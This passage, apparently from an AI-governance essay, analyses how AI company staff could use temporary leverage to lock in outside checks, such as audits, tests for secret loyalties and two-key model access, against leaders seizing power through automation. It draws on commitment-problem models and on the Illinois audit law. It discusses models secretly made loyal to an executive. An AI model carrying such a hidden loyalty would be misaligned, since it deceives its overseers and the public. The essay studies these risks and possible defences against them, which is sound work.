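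Whether staff get early warning also depends on who builds the replacement. The recruits inside the Wapping plant knew the most about it in advance, but they would have risked their new jobs by talking. Some information leaked, but the plan still worked. If an AI company's leaders choose who works on the systems that will replace the rest of the staff, the people who find out first may have the least reason to warn the others.

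AI staff may also have less time to act on a warning. The dock workers' union studied mechanisation in 1957, about ten years before containers had their biggest effects. The Times printed its last Linotype issue four years after its 1974 contract. An AI company could give every team a new model in an afternoon, though it would also need time to reorganise.

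## Turning temporary leverage into lasting limits

The dock workers and printers bargained mainly over money and jobs, and an employer can put money into a fund before the workers lose their power. AI staff who want to prevent a power grab need their leaders to show restraint years later, which nobody can deliver in advance. Even leaders who promise this sincerely might have little reason to keep their word once AI does the staff's work. This is a commitment problem, in which a side that is losing power cannot rely on the other side to keep its promises afterwards.

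### Why the promise fails

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company's leaders would lose 60 units from a stoppage today but only 5 from one after automation. To avoid a stoppage, they promise the staff a concession that requires the leaders to give up 40 units today and another 40 after automation.

| | Today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders save by breaking the promise | 40 | 40 |
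| What a stoppage then costs them | 60 | 5 |
| Net result of breaking the promise | Lose 20 | Gain 35 |

The leaders will make today's concession. After automation, they would be better off breaking their promise and accepting the stoppage than keeping it, so staff should give the post-automation half of the promise almost no weight. That half becomes credible only if someone other than the staff can impose a penalty of more than 40 for breaking it. If that outsider would catch only a quarter of breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 160.

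A binding promise is also harder to win. Leaders who expect to break the later promise give up only 40. If they can't break it, they give up 80, and they might prefer to concede nothing and endure both stoppages, losing a total of 65. Staff with only this much leverage would have to ask for a smaller concession.

How much a limit burdens a leader depends on what the leader wants to do. An outside test for secret loyalties might cause an honest leader a little delay and paperwork, but be 20 times as burdensome to a leader who wants a secretly loyal model. Staff are most likely to win the limits that an honest leader would hardly notice.

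### How the same problem causes wars

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used commitment problems to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. War is costly, so there is always some peaceful settlement that both would prefer. But a state that is getting weaker may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because its rival can't commit to not demanding more once the rival is stronger. The weakening state fights now to avoid the peace it would later have to accept.

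Fearon's main example is Russia before the First World War. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, against Austria's interests. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria could not have held it to that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though it made Germany more willing to risk one.

A third party able to guarantee the agreement would solve the problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but can't trust each other without an effective sheriff. States have no such enforcer, but AI companies are subject to courts and governments, at least until a power grab succeeds.

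Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large the shift in power has to be. Let d be the share of the disputed value that fighting destroys, and Δ the coming fall in the weakening side's chance of winning. If both sides care enough about the future, the weakening side prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

For example, if fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, the weakening side fights when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 25 percentage points (0.2 ÷ 0.8).

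When power shifts gradually, the two sides may never fight. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its rival stronger. As long as each transfer shifts power only slightly, the rival can keep demanding a little more. Each demand leaves the weakening state indifferent between accepting and fighting, so it accepts.

This is discouraging for AI staff, because the weakening state in the model understands exactly what is happening. So even staff who foresaw the whole process could lose out to gradual automation. They would have a stronger reason to strike just before an abrupt loss of leverage, if they could see it coming.

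In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell likens the puzzle of costly wars to an older one about strikes, which also hurt both sides. In his model, a side that fights can permanently secure a share of the benefits, but a strike by AI staff can do this only if it leaves something lasting in place.

### Why people with temporary power ask for institutions

In the nineteenth century, the rulers of many Western countries gave poorer men the vote, although this was likely to raise the rulers' own taxes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did it to prevent revolution. Rulers could have handed out money instead, but the poor would have known that the payments would stop when the danger passed. The vote gave the poor a say over taxes in later years too.

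In their model, a revolution is feasible in any given period with probability q and hopeless otherwise. If q is high, the rulers can keep the peace with payments, because the threat will soon return and force them to keep paying. If q is low, the poor won't settle for a payment, and the rulers have to extend the vote. The paper suggests that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state.

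A group about to lose its power has more reason to demand a lasting institution than one that will stay powerful. AI staff appear to be about to lose theirs. A bonus or a promise about one contract would be a one-off favour, and they may have no means of getting another.

The model should be used with caution, partly because Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition that contains this result, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction. They also assume that rulers can't take the vote back, on the grounds that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. A company could quickly abolish a staff committee. Dispensable staff may also lose their jobs, whereas poor citizens who got the vote remained citizens, so somebody else would have to hold whatever power the staff win.

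Leaders may distrust the staff for similar reasons. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, and Fearon says a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A chief executive might worry that staff with a veto over changes to training code would use it to demand higher pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, names commitment problems as a reason inefficient institutions often persist. Leaders might accept an outside body with a narrow task more readily than a staff veto.

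### Which proposed limits would survive

A lasting limit needs somebody who can penalize leaders for breaching it when the staff no longer can. It also matters whether the limit binds leaders or only lets other people find out what they have done.

| Proposed limit | Who could enforce it once staff are dispensable | Effect on leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Individual right to refuse work | A court, if the right is in the contract | Binds them not to punish the employee |
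| Internal ethics board | Usually nobody outside the company | Informs them, unless it has its own powers |
| Company safety policy | Leaders themselves, or a state that penalises breaches | Binds them until they change it |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them | Informs others |
| Union recognition | An arbitration body, but only for the duty to negotiate | Binds them to talk |
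| Whistleblower protection | Courts or an attorney general | Informs others |
| Statutory audit | A state attorney general | Mostly informs others |

DeepMind's union organisers want an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. This could help during the transition window by making refusal safer. After automation, an employee could refuse to insert a secret loyalty and keep her job, but an AI system could do the work instead. Forethought recommends that companies train the AI systems that do research to refuse such requests. Those systems would still refuse after the staff had gone, but only if the company's leaders couldn't train the refusal away.

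The organisers also want an independent ethics body, which DeepMind's founders thought they had secured when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Lovely, they turned down an offer from Facebook for twice as much because they thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't share their ethical concerns. Zuckerberg had refused a clause guaranteeing an independent ethics board. Google accepted such a clause and agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology. The board reportedly met only once, in 2015.

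DeepMind's sale to Google is an example of a commitment problem. The founders had a lot of leverage before the sale and much less after it. The promises were in a contract, but the people best placed to enforce it now worked for Google. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. A new board would need members the company's leaders couldn't dismiss and access they couldn't withdraw. It would still need a court or regulator to act when the leaders ignored it.

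Company safety policies are easier to change than contracts. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Competition may be a good reason to change a policy, and Anthropic made the change openly. But its staff still had plenty of leverage, and leaders would find such a change even easier once the staff had none.

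So far, embedded evaluators also depend on the company's consent. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, urged it to keep its promise of access for outside evaluators. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Their letter doesn't show that OpenAI intended either, but an evaluator who needs the leaders' consent to stay can't stop them from ending its access. The evaluator could still tell the public that the access had ended, which would be useful if somebody was ready to respond.

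A union with legal backing can still lack power over what matters. If the DeepMind unions won a ballot, the company would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The law would mainly require it to negotiate, however. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had treated earlier, voluntary talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. A union normally backs its demands by threatening to strike, but after automation leaders might lose only 5 from that threat. Before then, a union could bargain for limits that other bodies would enforce.

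Courts can enforce whistleblower protection for decades, but it works only if somebody sees the wrongdoing, and fewer people are there to see it as AI systems replace staff. Britain's ban on contract terms that block protected disclosures, for example, doesn't help if AI systems have inserted a secret loyalty and no employee knows about it.

### What the Illinois audit law covers

In July 2026 Illinois passed the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that they do. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the findings.

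Unlike a staff committee, the law would still apply if the company had no staff. It passes the first part of the enforcement test because someone outside the company can punish a breach. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The penalty is too small to deter anyone planning a power grab. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit rule applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and $3 million is 0.6% of that. The law would mainly deter leaders who fear how customers, investors or governments would react to the audit.

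It also wasn't written with power grabs in mind. The text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
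- It carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might do none of these things. It would be under its developer's control, and the executive could be overseeing everything it did. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Some of the law's requirements could still help. A company's framework has to explain how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders, and the auditor has to assess its internal controls. But a chief executive might be the person who authorises changes. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the public and the state receive a redacted report. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another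 agreed schedule.

The law's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who noticed missing logs might not qualify. The law also rules out private lawsuits, according to Morrison Foerster, so employees would depend heavily on the attorney general.

Staff could make the law more useful by getting specific promises into their company's framework. For example, the framework could state that every internal use of a frontier model, including by executives, leaves a record that the auditor can read. Leaders who switched the records off would then be breaking their own framework, which the attorney general can penalise. They could rewrite the framework first, but they would have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which would at least give some warning.

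The audits and frameworks don't start until January 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the staff at the leading company might be dispensable before the first audit.

### What a stronger limit would need

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It identifies two kinds that a leader can't remove alone: government oversight and terms of service enforced by technical controls. It also expects other safeguards to be harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them.

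Large customers could penalize companies more heavily than Illinois can. A government might buy AI systems only from companies that let outsiders test for secret loyalties, and cancel the contract if a company stopped the tests. In the two-period example, a contract worth 100 to the leaders would be enough if they had at least an even chance of losing it, since half of 100 is more than 40. But the customer would have to be willing to go without the system, which could be difficult for an army that relied on it.

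A limit can also prevent a breach instead of punishing it. For example, an outside body might hold one of two digital keys needed to change a model that governments use. The company's leaders could still alter a private copy, so customers would need a way to check which version they were running. Forethought recommends security that works even against senior executives.

Leaders sometimes have reason to give up some of their new power voluntarily. Fearon notes that a state growing stronger may benefit from limiting its new strength, because this can persuade others not to attack. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI company could similarly share its most capable systems with several independent groups, as Forethought recommends. The groups could use them to look for hidden loyalties, and the leaders would avoid a walkout.

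Each leader might also fear what another would do with total control. Forethought argues that even very powerful people have good reason to support protections if they don't know who will end up in charge. An executive who trusts herself completely may still want an outside check on her successor.

### The case against acting early

Acting early could lead companies to automate sooner. In the two-period example, automation cuts the cost of a stoppage from 60 to 5, so leaders who expect one would pay up to 55 more to automate in time. The Washington Post trained its managers for much the same reason. AI companies are probably already automating coding and research as fast as they can, which is the usual reply to this concern, but it's less clear that they are making emergency plans for a walkout as fast as they can. The incentive to automate also depends on what staff demand, because replacing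 them would free leaders from future demands for higher pay but not from a law or an outside audit.

Another worry is that a careful company would lose ground to a less careful one. Lovely considers the objection that OpenAI and SpaceX would take any military contracts Google gave up. He replies that workers at those companies have leverage too, and that one company's example can be powerful. The record so far favours the objection, since Palantir took over Project Maven when Google left.

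The objection that staff pressure would help rival companies is weaker against demands that take little time to meet. If Google let outsiders test its models for secret loyalties, a rival would gain perhaps a few days, whereas a three-month strike by its researchers could let a rival two months behind take the lead. Staff could reduce this risk by coordinating with people at other companies, or by demanding that their employer support a law that covers every AI company.

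Early action also uses up goodwill. Most employees may think a power grab very unlikely, and colleagues who gave up a bonus over one that never came might not join the next campaign. But staff can ask for better checks without accusing anybody. The controls that stop a chief executive from secretly altering a model would also stop a spy or a disgruntled engineer, so many people who trust their leaders would support these controls, though a strike is harder to justify on those grounds.

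The most principled objection is that nobody elected the staff. They are a few thousand well-paid people with unusual views about technology, and they could use the same leverage to block a policy that most voters want. OpenAI's staff have already overruled the board meant to supervise their chief executive. The objection also applies to staff who ask Google to stop supplying an elected government, even if they are right about the contract.

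Staff can best answer this objection by demanding limits that courts, regulators or legislatures would control. A permanent staff veto would concentrate power in another small group, and it would stop working once leaders no longer needed the staff. A rule against secretly altering models would restrain staff as well as leaders. The objection would still partly apply, because staff would be choosing which rule to demand, but elected officials could change the rule later.

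### Agreeing on a trigger instead

Staff could avoid some of these drawbacks by agreeing now to act only if a particular event occurs, such as evaluators losing access to a model that executives still use. They would keep the goodwill they have until there was evidence to show their colleagues. But the event may come after staff have lost their leverage.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leaders will attempt a power grab, and that preventing it would be worth 1,000 to the staff. Campaigning for a limit has a downside of 10 on the same scale. If staff campaign now, they have a 50% chance of winning a limit that would prevent the attempt. If they wait for a trigger, the evidence raises their chance to 80%, but only if the trigger comes while the leaders still need them.

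- Acting now is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 15.
- Waiting is worth 0.05 × x × (0.8 × 1,000 − 10) = 39.5x, where x is the chance that the trigger comes in time.

Waiting is therefore better if x is above about 38%, although false alarms, which this ignores, would make it somewhat less attractive. The numbers are invented, but staff considering a trigger would have to estimate x, which would be hard because forecasts of when they will become dispensable are so uncertain.

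Staff don't have to use the same approach for everything. Asking for an outside audit now is much easier than striking, and the audit could reveal the event that would trigger a strike. Without an outside source of information, company leaders could control whether staff learned that the event had occurred. The summaries that companies must send to Illinois wouldn't solve this, because the law exempts those summaries from public disclosure.

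A trigger can also fail because the people who agreed to it have changed. Some will have left, and others may have been promoted or have more shares to lose. Fearon points out that a weakening state would not lose its bargaining power if it could commit itself to fight later. Staff also have difficulty committing themselves, because an employee who sincerely promises to walk out next year may no longer want to when the time comes. Each could deposit money with a lawyer and lose it if she broke her promise, but that might not deter a wealthy engineer.

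A calendar date is harder to hide or dispute than most events. Staff might announce that they will stop improving models on 1 March unless the company has signed an audit agreement that it can't cancel alone. But leaders would then know exactly how long they had to prepare, and might use the time to train replacements. If the company no longer needed its staff by 1 March, the leaders would lose only 5 even if all of them walked out.
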